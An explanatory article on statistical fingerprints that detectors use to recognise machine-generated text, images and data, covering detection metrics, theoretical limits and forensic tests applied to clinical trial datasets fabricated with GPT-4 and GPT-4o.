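# Statistical Fingerprints of Machine-Generated Data, Text, Images and Behaviour, and How They Fade as Generators Improve

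## What statistical fingerprints are and how detection is measured

A statistical fingerprint is a measurable regularity in a generator's output that is rarer in genuine material and that nobody put there on purpose. A generator here is any program that produces data, text, images or actions, such as a language model that drafts an abstract or a software agent that navigates a website. In a well-known case from November 2023, the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, invent records for a clinical trial with 300 patients. The records favoured one of two corneal transplant operations that a real trial had found about equally good. The biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and a colleague examined the records and found too many patients whose ages ended in 7 or 8, according to *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical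 trial results*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Adults' ages end in each digit about equally often, so about 60 of the 300 patients would be expected to have such ages by chance.

The ages are a trace in numbers, and so is the lack of correlation Wilkinson noticed between patients' eye exams before and after surgery. Names that did not fit a patient's recorded sex are a trace in content, as is a word or sentence pattern that a generator uses unusually often in prose. Programs that act on a website leave traces in their behaviour, including how they type, scroll and move the pointer, and how long they wait between actions.

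Some marks of origin are deliberate. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a generator's maker adds to its output so that others can recognise it, and a provenance record is signed information about where a file or request came from. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark for text detectors, distinguishes passive detection, which uses only the item itself, from active methods, which need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator. Accidental traces matter most when that cooperation is missing, as it would be if a fraudster invented a trial.

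### Why generators leave traces

Real data carry traces of how they were collected. Clinics close at weekends, patients skip appointments, and surgeons measure the same eye more than once. A program that generates the rows of a table involves no such process and reproduces only what such tables look like. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, a post on the blog Science Surf, reports a check of the 2023 file that found no missing values, which the blogger considered impossible in real life. Deciding what counts as a trace requires knowledge of real data, though, and experts can disagree. The same blogger did not expect a high correlation between sight before and after surgery, while Wilkinson had listed the lack of one as a problem.

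Language models also leave traces in their choice of words. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a sampling routine draws one. In *SnapJudge*, a study of detection in mathematical papers, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) point out that ordinary prose offers many ways to express an idea and that a model's choices among them leave traces. A formal proof gives less room for choice, but their detector still caught 92% of the proofs that leading models wrote, at a setting meant to flag only one human passage in a thousand.

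Models generate numbers by the same process. When a model writes "57" in a column of ages, it has drawn a token that was probable after the preceding ones, rather than recording a measurement or using a random number generator. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) showed that models asked for random numbers avoid certain values even at a very high temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the draw. It attributed this to the models reproducing human preferences from their training text.

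That explanation is probably incomplete. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) directly computed the probabilities that freely downloadable models give to each number in a range, without sampling. Ansari used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap. A ten-sided die that never shows 10 and shows 7 twice as often as it should is 0.1 from a fair one. Ansari could compare two versions of 15 models, the base version, trained only to continue text, and the version after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. With a range of 1 to 30, all 15 were further from an even spread after tuning. Google's gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 to 0.966, about the maximum possible with 30 numbers, and the tuned version answered 17 practically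 every time. A common restriction on sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens, added only about 0.035 to the distance, so the narrowing comes from the models themselves.

Ansari also found that base versions gave multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned versions almost never gave them. The psychological account of human number choice that Ansari used for comparison does not include this aversion to round numbers. These results may not explain the 7s and 8s in the fabricated trial, because GPT-4 was not among the models tested and giving a single number on request is a simpler task than generating a column of ages.

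Instruction tuning also makes prose less varied. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment in which tuned models used present participle clauses ("Looking at the results, we...") two to five times as often as people did, while base versions of Meta's Llama models came closer to human writing. One likely cause is training on ratings, in which raters pick the better of two answers to the same request and the model learns to produce more of what they picked. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the phrase "rather than" was seven times as frequent in language technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019, and more frequent still in papers written by GPT models. Raters favoured answers containing it. The researchers conjecture that raters credit the phrase in each single answer,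 but can't tell from comparing two answers how tiresome it becomes over a whole text.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models already lean toward the same outputs under certain prompts, and concluded that tuning reveals and amplifies this pattern. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found that tuning had no statistically significant effect on how far a model's style departs from its training text. This null result is weak evidence against paired comparisons like Ansari's, and tuning may affect style and number choice differently. Newer models also don't always write more like people. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), tuned models from 2025 had less varied grammar and vocabulary than both older models and English news writing.

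### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is a test or trained classifier that gives each item a score and flags it as machine-made if the score passes a threshold. For text, the score is often based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a given language model predicts a sequence of words. Perplexity is calculated by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the successive words, taking the nth root, where n is the number of words, and inverting the result. Suppose a model gave the three words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, which means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from four equally likely words. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because the generator picked likely words. A person who writes in stock phrases will also score low, so low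 perplexity alone does not prove that a machine wrote the text.

*AEyeDE* (2026) describes a related detector, GLTR, which measures how high each word ranks in a model's list of candidates and averages the ranks over the text. GLTR's results depend heavily on the threshold. In figures that *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces from a large benchmark, GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts with the threshold at 0.5 and 0.05% of the same human texts with the threshold at 0.95.

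The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000 student-written essays, the rate is 1%. The true positive rate is the share of machine-made items that it flags. If it catches 850 of 1,000 generated essays, the rate is 85% and the other 150 are misses. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so neither rate means much without the other.

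The probability that a flagged item is machine-made also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined items that are machine-made. If the detector just described checks 1,000 essays and 100 of them are generated, it will flag about 85 of the generated essays and 9 written by students. If only 10 are generated, it will flag 8 or 9 of those and about 10 written by students, so a flagged essay is more likely to be a student's own work than to be generated.

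Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic", sometimes just AUC), a single number that doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Glimpse* (2024) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

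A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a detector might give 1,000 machine texts scores between 0.5 and 0.9, and 1,000 human texts scores below 0.3, except for 20 that score above 0.95. Its AUROC is 0.98 because a machine text outscores a human one in 98% of pairings. But a false positive rate of at most 1% allows it to flag only ten human texts, so the threshold has to rise above 0.95, where the detector catches no machine text. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem in a real detector, which had an AUROC of 0.89 but caught less than 20% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate.

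AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no school or journal could use because they would accuse too many honest writers. Perrone and Romano therefore lead with the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate and treat AUROC as secondary. AUROC also doesn't show whether anyone can find the right threshold in practice. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one detector tested on Kazakh ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but was among those whose thresholds were set wrongly. A public detector trained on English flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh, and its AUROC of 0.292 means that it usually scored human text as more machine-like than machine text.

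Even at a stated false positive rate, a detector's true positive rate depends on the kind of machine text it is tested on. Perrone and Romano ran Fast-DetectGPT, a probability-based detector, on the output of four small open models. It caught 91.2% of the texts the models wrote outright, but 30.8% of the texts people wrote and the same models then reworded.

### Generator shift

Generator shift occurs when a detector is applied to output from a generator it was not built on. In Ansari's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B most often answers 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B most often answers 15. The base versions' answers don't reliably predict those of the tuned versions. A test built on Qwen3-4B that looked for too many 17s would therefore miss Qwen3-1.7B, although both models are about equally far from random.

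The difficulty of detecting text from unfamiliar models was already known in 2024, when the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch called detectors trained on ChatGPT "mostly useless" on text from other models such as Llama, and vice versa (quoted in Pappas, *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, 2024). More recent results are mixed. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) found that a detector trained on one GPT model often worked on several others. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one detector failed on GPT-5.2 but not on Google's Gemini, while another did the opposite. Such failures cannot be explained simply by newer generators writing more like humans, since a different detector still catches their text.

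Whenever a detector fails on a new generator, we should therefore ask whether retraining it on that generator's output restores its performance. If it does, the trace has moved and the detector was checking for it in the old place. Otherwise, the trace may have shrunk. Retraining cannot help once machine output has exactly the same distribution as genuine data.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found that when OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, the commercial detector Pangram recognised only 34% of the model's scientific abstracts as wholly or partly machine-written, after near-perfect results on older models. Pangram's own test at the time gave 99.5%, and the paper could not say for certain why the figures differed. Pangram did much better on the paper's abstracts after an update in May, but the detector had remained in service for the two months before it.

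Retraining reverses other losses in detection only partly. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) set their detectors to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the abstracts it had rewritten. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the abstracts rewritten by a new Meta model, Muse-Glimmer. A single detector trained on all 23 versions in the study, including Muse-Glimmer, still missed a third of that model's rewrites. The trace had evidently not vanished, since detectors trained on one version did so well, but a single detector lost some accuracy by covering every version. Incomplete recovery may therefore come from the detector's design as well as from a fainter trace, and telling the two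 apart requires a comparison with a detector trained on the new generator alone.

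## How far detection can go in principle

Retraining a detector helps only if the generator's output still differs enough from genuine material, and total variation distance puts a number on "enough". Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for a detector that judges one item at a time,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. The limit applies to every possible detector, however recently its makers retrained it.

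A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it lets through. The two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the flagged group differ by at most their total variation distance, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most that distance. The true positive rate also can't exceed 1.

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The highest curve that these two limits allow starts at a height of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle in the top left corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting that area from 1 gives the formula.

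| Distance between the sources (TV) | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

A school that wants to catch 90% of generated essays while accusing only 1% of honest writers needs the two kinds of essay to overlap very little.

The loaded die described earlier is at a distance of 0.1 from a fair one. For a single roll, the best detector ranks a 7 as most suspicious and a 10 as least, and its AUROC is 0.59, just under the ceiling. Other pairs of sources can fall further below the ceiling. At a distance of 0.5, the best detector's AUROC can be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.875, depending on how the sources differ.

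John Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected to the bound because a language model draws its tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which can produce only a limited set of sequences. Strictly speaking, the model's distance from human writing is therefore almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no detector could exploit this in a reasonable time without knowing the number that started the sequence. They proved that the bound still holds for practical detectors, with a negligible correction.

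### How evidence accumulates

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but thought it too pessimistic for many real situations. Someone who suspects that a program runs a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. Detection then depends on the distance between whole collections of human and machine posts, which approaches 1 as the collections grow, as long as the distance for a single post isn't zero.

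Their proof relies on counting. If the distance for one sample is δ, some feature appears in human samples with probability p and in machine samples with probability p + δ. The detector collects n samples and flags the source if the share with that feature is above p + δ/2. For independent samples, the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss are each at most e^(−nδ²/2). Because δ is squared, the detector needs about four times as many samples for the same guarantee when the distance is halved.

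In an invented example, 20% of genuine ages end in 7 or 8, while a generator produces such ages 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits. The distance for one record is 0.1, so a detector that judged each record alone could catch at most 11% of the generated ones at a 1% false positive rate. In files of 230 records, genuine files contain 46 such ages on average and only about 1% contain more than 60, while the generator's files average 69 and about 90% contain more than 60. If the generator produced such ages 25% of the time, the same detection rate and false positive rate would require about 880 records. A file of 300 patients, the size of the fabricated corneal trial, would be large enough to detect the first generator, but the test would miss more than half of the second generator's files.

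Some traces can be detected with far fewer records. If 5% of a generator's records contained an impossible date and genuine records never did, a sample of 45 from the generator would have a 90% chance of including at least one such date, with no risk of a false alarm. The inverse-square rule applies to features that are also common in genuine material, as odd-looking ages and favourite words usually are.

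Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. When they gave a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This is a larger gain than their theory suggests. If the scores followed a bell curve, adding a second independent score would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed.

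### What the argument assumes

The counting argument requires independent samples. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for correlation, but it requires more samples when the correlation is stronger or the correlated groups are larger. In the invented trial, if the 230 rows covered both eyes of 115 patients, each patient's age would appear twice, so the file would contain only 115 independent ages.

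Machine text may also contain passages that a person could just as well have written. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) treats a share α of a machine text as human-like, which in effect reduces the distance δ to (1 − α)δ. If half the text is human-like, the detector needs about four times as much text. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) extends this analysis to sentences that depend on one another.

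Heavy editing can make machine-generated text impossible to detect, however long the text is. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, modelled texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and an editor replaces some share of the machine's tokens. They divided the machine's probability for each token by a human writer's and took the largest ratio, r, for the writer whom the machine most resembles by this measure. If the editor replaces at least a share 1 − 1/r of the tokens, some pattern of edits gives the text exactly the same distribution as that writer's. Below that share, a suitable test's error rate approaches zero as the text gets longer. For the invented ages, r is 30/20, or 1.5, so the boundary is one third. This is a worst case, since real editors don't know the probabilities and rarely edit with such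 precision. The test that reaches the boundary is also impractical, because it requires knowing how every possible human writer chooses words and how much editing took place.

Simple tests also depend on knowing the genuine distribution. Suppose 22% of the ages in a clinic's genuine records end in 7 or 8, perhaps because of whom it treats, but the test assumes 20%. With 230 records, the test would wrongly flag about 6% of such files instead of 1%. With 880 records it would flag about a fifth, and with 10,000 nearly all, because more data makes a test more sensitive to any departure from its reference, including one with an innocent cause.

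It isn't obvious which people the human reference distribution should represent. In *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023) point out that the "human" distribution for a kind of painting could be Monet's, that of the impressionists as a group, or that of a class learning to paint like them. A machine may be undetectable against one of these and easy to detect against another. For example, a generator might match the overall distribution of human writing so well that nobody could identify any single text. But if it ran one account, its posts would vary in style as if many people had written them, and a reader with a hundred posts could notice. If a model instead writes like one particular group, the bound implies that a detector must either miss much of the model's text or flag many members of that group.

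The distance also depends on the task. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks that Wikipedia editors use them for, such as summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. These tasks leave less freedom than writing an article from scratch, and the results were closer to human text. Compared with freely written articles, accuracy was up to 32% lower for detectors that need no training examples and up to 10% lower for detectors trained on examples.

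### Why a better generator can be easier to detect

The bound alone does not show how detectable future models will be. Sadasivan and colleagues also assumed that more advanced models come closer to human text, and supported this with two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, where they could calculate the distance exactly. The distance shrank as the networks grew. In the second, they compared text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with text from the web. Distances between real texts are too hard to estimate directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Larger models again came closer. This is weak evidence about the full distance, because sorting words into five groups hides most differences in wording.

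Both experiments also used models trained only to predict text. Such a model improves by giving higher probabilities to what people actually wrote, which tends to bring its text closer to human writing. Tuning aims at usefulness instead, and the most useful answer may be one that few people would write. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, a model that helps people with moderate English could produce text that is both better than theirs and different from it.

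Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested this by having base models and their tuned versions continue the same openings from human-written scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original and filtered out incoherent output from the base models. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

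These detectors may have learned to look for the style of tuned models, in which case the low figures for base models wouldn't prove that base models write more like people. But another measure used no detector. For each word in a text, it found the longest sequence starting there that also occurs in a large collection of writing from before 2023, then averaged the lengths. In all five kinds of text, human writing had the most overlap, base models less, and tuned models the least. Overlap with existing text is only one aspect of resemblance, but this result is consistent with the detectors' results.

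*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025) reports a similar result for Meta's Llama-7B. Training on ratings improved the model's answers to questions, as judged by simulated raters, but made them longer, more repetitive and easier for both kinds of detector in the study to catch. Such an effect can be large. In Ansari's number task, the measured distances imply that the AUROC for telling one answer by gemma-3-4b from a fair draw can be at most 0.63 for the base version and 0.999 for the tuned one.

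Tuning can also reduce the distance. If customers tire of a recognisable style, makers have a reason to train it away. Sadasivan and colleagues were concerned with people who deliberately train a model to imitate human writing. Makers can also increase the distance on purpose by adding a watermark. How detectable the next generator will be therefore depends on both how capable it is and what its makers optimise for.

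### Dimension and complexity

*The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (Aczel, Vettor and colleagues, 2025) proves that if generated images have exactly the same distribution as real ones, no detector can be more accurate than one that always guesses the more common kind. If 90% of images are real, calling every image real is right 90% of the time but catches no fakes. The paper's experiments examine what makes detection easier or harder while the two distributions still differ.

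The researchers took 19 collections of images, reduced or padded the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained a separate diffusion model on each collection to generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained six detectors per collection on equal numbers of real and generated images, so guessing would be right half the time. They measured each collection's complexity by how much the PNG image format could compress it. Compressibility stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, because no algorithm can compute that length.

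Detection worked best on images of medium complexity. The six detectors averaged 82% accuracy on handwritten digits and 76% on small greyscale pictures of clothing, both of which compress well. They averaged about 99% on satellite images and photographs of skin, but 85% on photographs of food, which compress poorly. Aczel and colleagues explain that the generator learns simple images almost perfectly, while its errors in very varied images are hard to tell from natural variety.

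The results for individual detectors suggest that the two declines have different causes. On the food photographs, the smallest detector was right 58% of the time, but the largest, which was pretrained on a big image collection and then trained further, reached 99.9%. The generator's trace was clearly there, but the smallest detector missed it. On the four simplest collections, the largest detector scored between 94% and 99%, so the trace was probably fainter there but still far from gone.

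Detectors generally did better on data with more dimensions, which for images means more pixels. Aczel and colleagues trained generators on one collection of medical scans at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. Most detectors did fairly poorly at the lowest resolution and slightly better at the middle one, and all were very accurate at the highest. Extra pixels give a detector more evidence, as extra records do, although neighbouring pixels are far from independent. They also give the generator more to get right, and its images became less faithful as the resolution rose. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so a generator that handled fine detail better might be at much less of a disadvantage at high resolution.

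The word "unwinnable" in the title depends on the proof and on the expectation that generators will eventually match real images. The experiments don't test that expectation, since they used one generator design at one point in time, and the best detector was right at least 93.8% of the time on every collection.

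## Clinical trial data fabricated with GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Auditors and journal editors tested for invented numbers long before language models could produce them. Their tests look for regularities that genuine numbers have and that numbers made up by people tend to lack. Each test is valid only for certain kinds of data, and some of the best-known tests could not have exposed the files that GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o fabricated.

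### Tests of digits

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, such as invoice amounts. The first digit is d with probability log₁₀((d + 1)/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. For example, a quantity that grows by a steady percentage must double to get from 1 to 2 but grow by only a ninth to get from 9 to 10, so its first digit is 1 for much longer than it is 9.

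To test a set of numbers, an auditor counts how often each first digit occurs, subtracts the count predicted by Benford's law, squares the difference and divides it by the predicted count. The sum over the nine digits is the chi-square statistic. Numbers that follow the law give a sum above 20.1 only about 1% of the time. If the first digits are evenly spread, about 50 numbers are enough to reach that value. The test is invalid for quantities with a narrow range. For example, almost every adult's height in centimetres starts with a 1, and the first digits of patients' ages depend on whom a trial admits.

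People who know Benford's law can choose first digits that fit it. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) models a trader who takes the first digit of each customs declaration from a Benford distribution and the remaining digits from somewhere else. The first-digit test flags such a trader no more often than an honest one. The paper therefore introduces tests that ignore the first digit and examine the rest, which are slightly uneven in a known way under Benford's law. In simulations with 500 declarations and a false positive rate of 1%, the combined test caught about 56% of traders who drew the remaining digits from a uniform distribution. For other sources of digits, the rate ranged from 8% to nearly 100%.

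The researchers also examined two real traders whom investigators in an EU country suspected. The first had 290 distinct values with unremarkable first digits (a p-value of about 0.6), but one of the new tests gave a p-value below 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of a departure at least this large if the data really follow the assumed pattern. The second trader's first digits also fitted the law, but the combined test gave a p-value of 0.004. This trader dealt in so few kinds of goods that there was little reason to expect the digits to fit. Neither result proves fraud, since lawful trading patterns can also affect digits. The new tests also need precisely recorded values. When the researchers cut honest simulated values to two significant digits, the combined test flagged every set.

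In a finely recorded measurement, such as a weight to the nearest 0.1 kg, each last digit should occur about 10% of the time, because nothing favours one over another. The chi-square calculation is the same, with ten digits and a 1% limit of 21.7. Suppose a file of 300 patients has 50 ages ending in 7, 50 ending in 8, and 25 ending in each of the other digits. The expected count is 30 for every digit, and the chi-square sum is 33.3. Genuine ages would produce a sum at least that large in fewer than one in 5,000 files.

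This test works only when the values spread widely compared with ten units of the last digit. If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, the ten possible last digits are almost equally common. If the standard deviation is 3 years, as it might be in a trial on students, the most common last digit appears about twice as often as the least common. The test also fails when honest staff round their readings, as nurses may do when they read blood pressure off a dial.

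### Tests of published tables

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible, using only the mean and the number of people behind it. If 25 people answer a question with whole numbers, the mean is a whole number divided by 25. A total of 86 gives 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so no set of answers gives 3.47. Only a quarter of two-decimal means are possible with 25 people, so a fabricator who invents ten such means independently has about a one in a million chance that all ten are possible. The test is valid only if the data are whole numbers, or have some other known step, and the paper gives the correct number of answers. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't rule any out.

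*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of fabricated results tables, calls such checks powerful when their assumptions hold, but notes that they were not designed for papers written entirely by a language model. A more basic problem with fabricated patient records is that if a program generates 300 rows and calculates the means from them, every mean passes the GRIM test, because it comes from an actual set of values.

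John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and former editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, developed a test for a trial's baseline table, which compares the groups before treatment. In a properly randomised trial, baseline differences arise only by chance, so their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024) recounts how the test exposed the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. Side effects in Fujii's trials were often equally common in every group. For example, 3 of 40 patients had headaches in the placebo group and in each of two treated groups. Carlisle then found that the baseline p-values were so unevenly spread that chance would produce such a result less than once in a decillion analyses. Fujii now has 172 retracted papers.

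*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) describes the current version of the method. For each baseline variable, the analyst recalculates the p-value in two or three ways from the means, standard deviations and group sizes, subtracts each p-value from 1, and keeps the result closest to 0.5, the least suspicious. To combine the variables, the analyst converts each result to a standard score, adds the scores, divides by the square root of the number of variables and converts back. A combined value near 0 means that the groups are too alike, and a value near 1 means that they are too different. If ten variables each give an unremarkable 0.2, the combined value is 0.004.

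That calculation treats the variables as independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4, the same ten results would combine to 0.11, which is ordinary. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, simulated properly randomised trials and found that even moderate correlation could cause many more false alarms. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, found that p-values were evenly spread for normally distributed measurements, but not for skewed ones or for yes-or-no variables in small samples. Klang and Olsson cite later simulations in which skewed data made little difference, so researchers still disagree about how serious a problem skew is. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* relies less on theory because it uses p-values from a large number of authentic trials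 as the reference.

Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials that the medical database PubMed indexed in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By chance, 10% of the trials should have had combined values in the top or bottom 5% of the range, but 26.2% did. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain 32 of these 149 trials. The share would drop to 9.2% if all the variables within each trial had a correlation of 0.8, but the researchers consider such strong correlation across all variables unlikely.

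An editor using this method to look for machine-made trials would therefore flag many trials that have other explanations. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) argues that only an investigation can distinguish fraud from honest error. The method could also miss machine-made trials. A program that generates both groups' baseline values from the same distributions in effect randomises its invented patients, so its baseline table should look normal.

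### What patient records reveal

Published tables reduce hundreds of values to a few means and percentages. In 2019 Carlisle decided that anyone submitting a randomised trial to *Anaesthesia* should also send a spreadsheet of each patient's data. Carlisle found false data in 67 of 153 such spreadsheets (44%), and 40 of the 153 (26%) had problems serious enough to make the trial unbelievable. Among trials without patient-level data, Carlisle judged only 2% to have flawed data and 1% to be unbelievable, according to the South African news site Medical Brief.

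Carlisle's "false data" covers more than fraud. Some spreadsheets contained copied rows or parts of columns, or too many of certain numerals. Others contained body mass indexes that did not match the patients' heights and weights, which may be simple mistakes.

*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) examined how the journal had caught its worst cases among 209 trials submitted between March 2019 and March 2020. The journal's checks had identified problems that would have justified retraction in 35 of the 138 trials that came with patient-level data, and in none of the other 71. These results do not independently confirm Carlisle's figures, because the studies cover overlapping submissions to the same journal.

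The comparison is also imperfect because the journal routinely requested spreadsheets from the countries that submitted the most trials and from authors whose papers it had provisionally accepted. Trials with and without spreadsheets may therefore have differed in quality. But Carlisle also reports that the false data in a spreadsheet could rarely be detected in the corresponding paper. The choice of countries can't explain this, since the spreadsheet and the paper describe the same trial.

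These trials date from before ChatGPT, and people working by hand probably left the traces in them. Copying a block of rows saves a person a lot of typing, but a program can easily produce new rows, so tests for duplicated patients may be less useful against it.

### The 2023 corneal trial

Giannaccare's group fabricated its 2023 trial as a complete file of patient records, so examiners could run tests that a published paper would not have allowed. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the file described 160 men and 140 women, nearly four times as many patients as the 77 in the real trial from 2010. The group used GPT-4 with Advanced Data Analysis, an add-on for statistics and charts. *Nature* asked Wilkinson and a colleague, Zewen Lu, to examine the file, and they found the mismatched names, the excess of ages ending in 7 or 8 and the missing link between eye tests before and after surgery.

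Wjst obtained the file and described further faults in the blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*. The file listed operations at weekends, when surgeons rarely schedule this kind of surgery. The records of patients with two treated eyes made no sense. Sharpness of vision took only five different values, and an unusually large number of patients were 17 years old. Wjst also ran a chi-square test on the second and third digits of two variables and found the digits unevenly distributed. The post notes that Benford's law did not apply to these variables.

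Other parts of the file passed inspection. Most measurements followed smooth bell curves, and the complications looked right for each operation. Wjst, who is not an ophthalmologist, saw no major flaw in the table of correlations. Wjst said a real clinical dataset would have been very helpful for comparison.

The cause of the surplus of 17-year-olds is unclear. Several of the models in Ansari's experiments favoured 17 when asked for a number, and GPT-4 might have done the same. But if 17 was the youngest permitted age, a program that drew ages from a bell curve and raised lower values to 17 would also have produced a surplus. The surplus would be a fingerprint of language models in particular only if it came from the model's choice of tokens, rather than from ordinary code that the model wrote.

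Wjst also pointed out that a fabricated trial would not appear in any study registry. That would expose a careless fraudster, but a more careful one could easily register the trial in advance. Of the 35 worst trials in the study by Bramley and colleagues, 33 had been registered.

Hanson (2023) interviewed both sides for *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*. Andrea Taloni, a co-author of the fabricated trial, said that the team had used a simple prompt and that a real fraudster could correct faults with further ones. Wilkinson, by contrast, argued that most fraudsters have little skill, and that people who don't know what genuine data look like can't describe them to the model. Wilkinson had also asked other people to generate datasets with GPT since the case, and found all of them "pretty poor".

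### Twenty-four files from GPT-4o

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) investigated this disagreement in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. They invented three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. In November 2024 they had the standard version of GPT-4o produce 12 datasets and ran 304 forensic tests on them, about 25 per dataset. Of these tests, 103 (33.9%) found a mark of fabrication. Seven kinds of mark account for 62 of the 103, and the causes given below are inferences from how such files are likely to be produced.

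| Mark of fabrication | Number found | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Names that do not fit the patient's recorded sex | 12 | The program chose names and sexes separately |
| First visits at weekends | 12 | The program drew dates from the whole calendar |
| Correlations below 0.1 between study variables | 12 | The program filled each column independently |
| Wrongly calculated ages | 9 | The ages did not follow from the dates |
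| Repeated patterns in last digits | 7 | Favourite numbers or crude rounding |
| Suspicious distribution shapes | 6 | Curves that were too simple, or values piled up at a limit |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 | Values bunched where an even spread was expected |

Most of these faults concern relationships between columns, or between the data and facts outside the file. A generator can produce realistic lists of names and sexes but pair them wrongly. If a program picks dates at random, about two in seven fall at a weekend, and a file with only 20 patients has about a 0.1% chance of containing no weekend dates. Checking for weekend dates is therefore a very powerful test, as long as the clinic closes at weekends.

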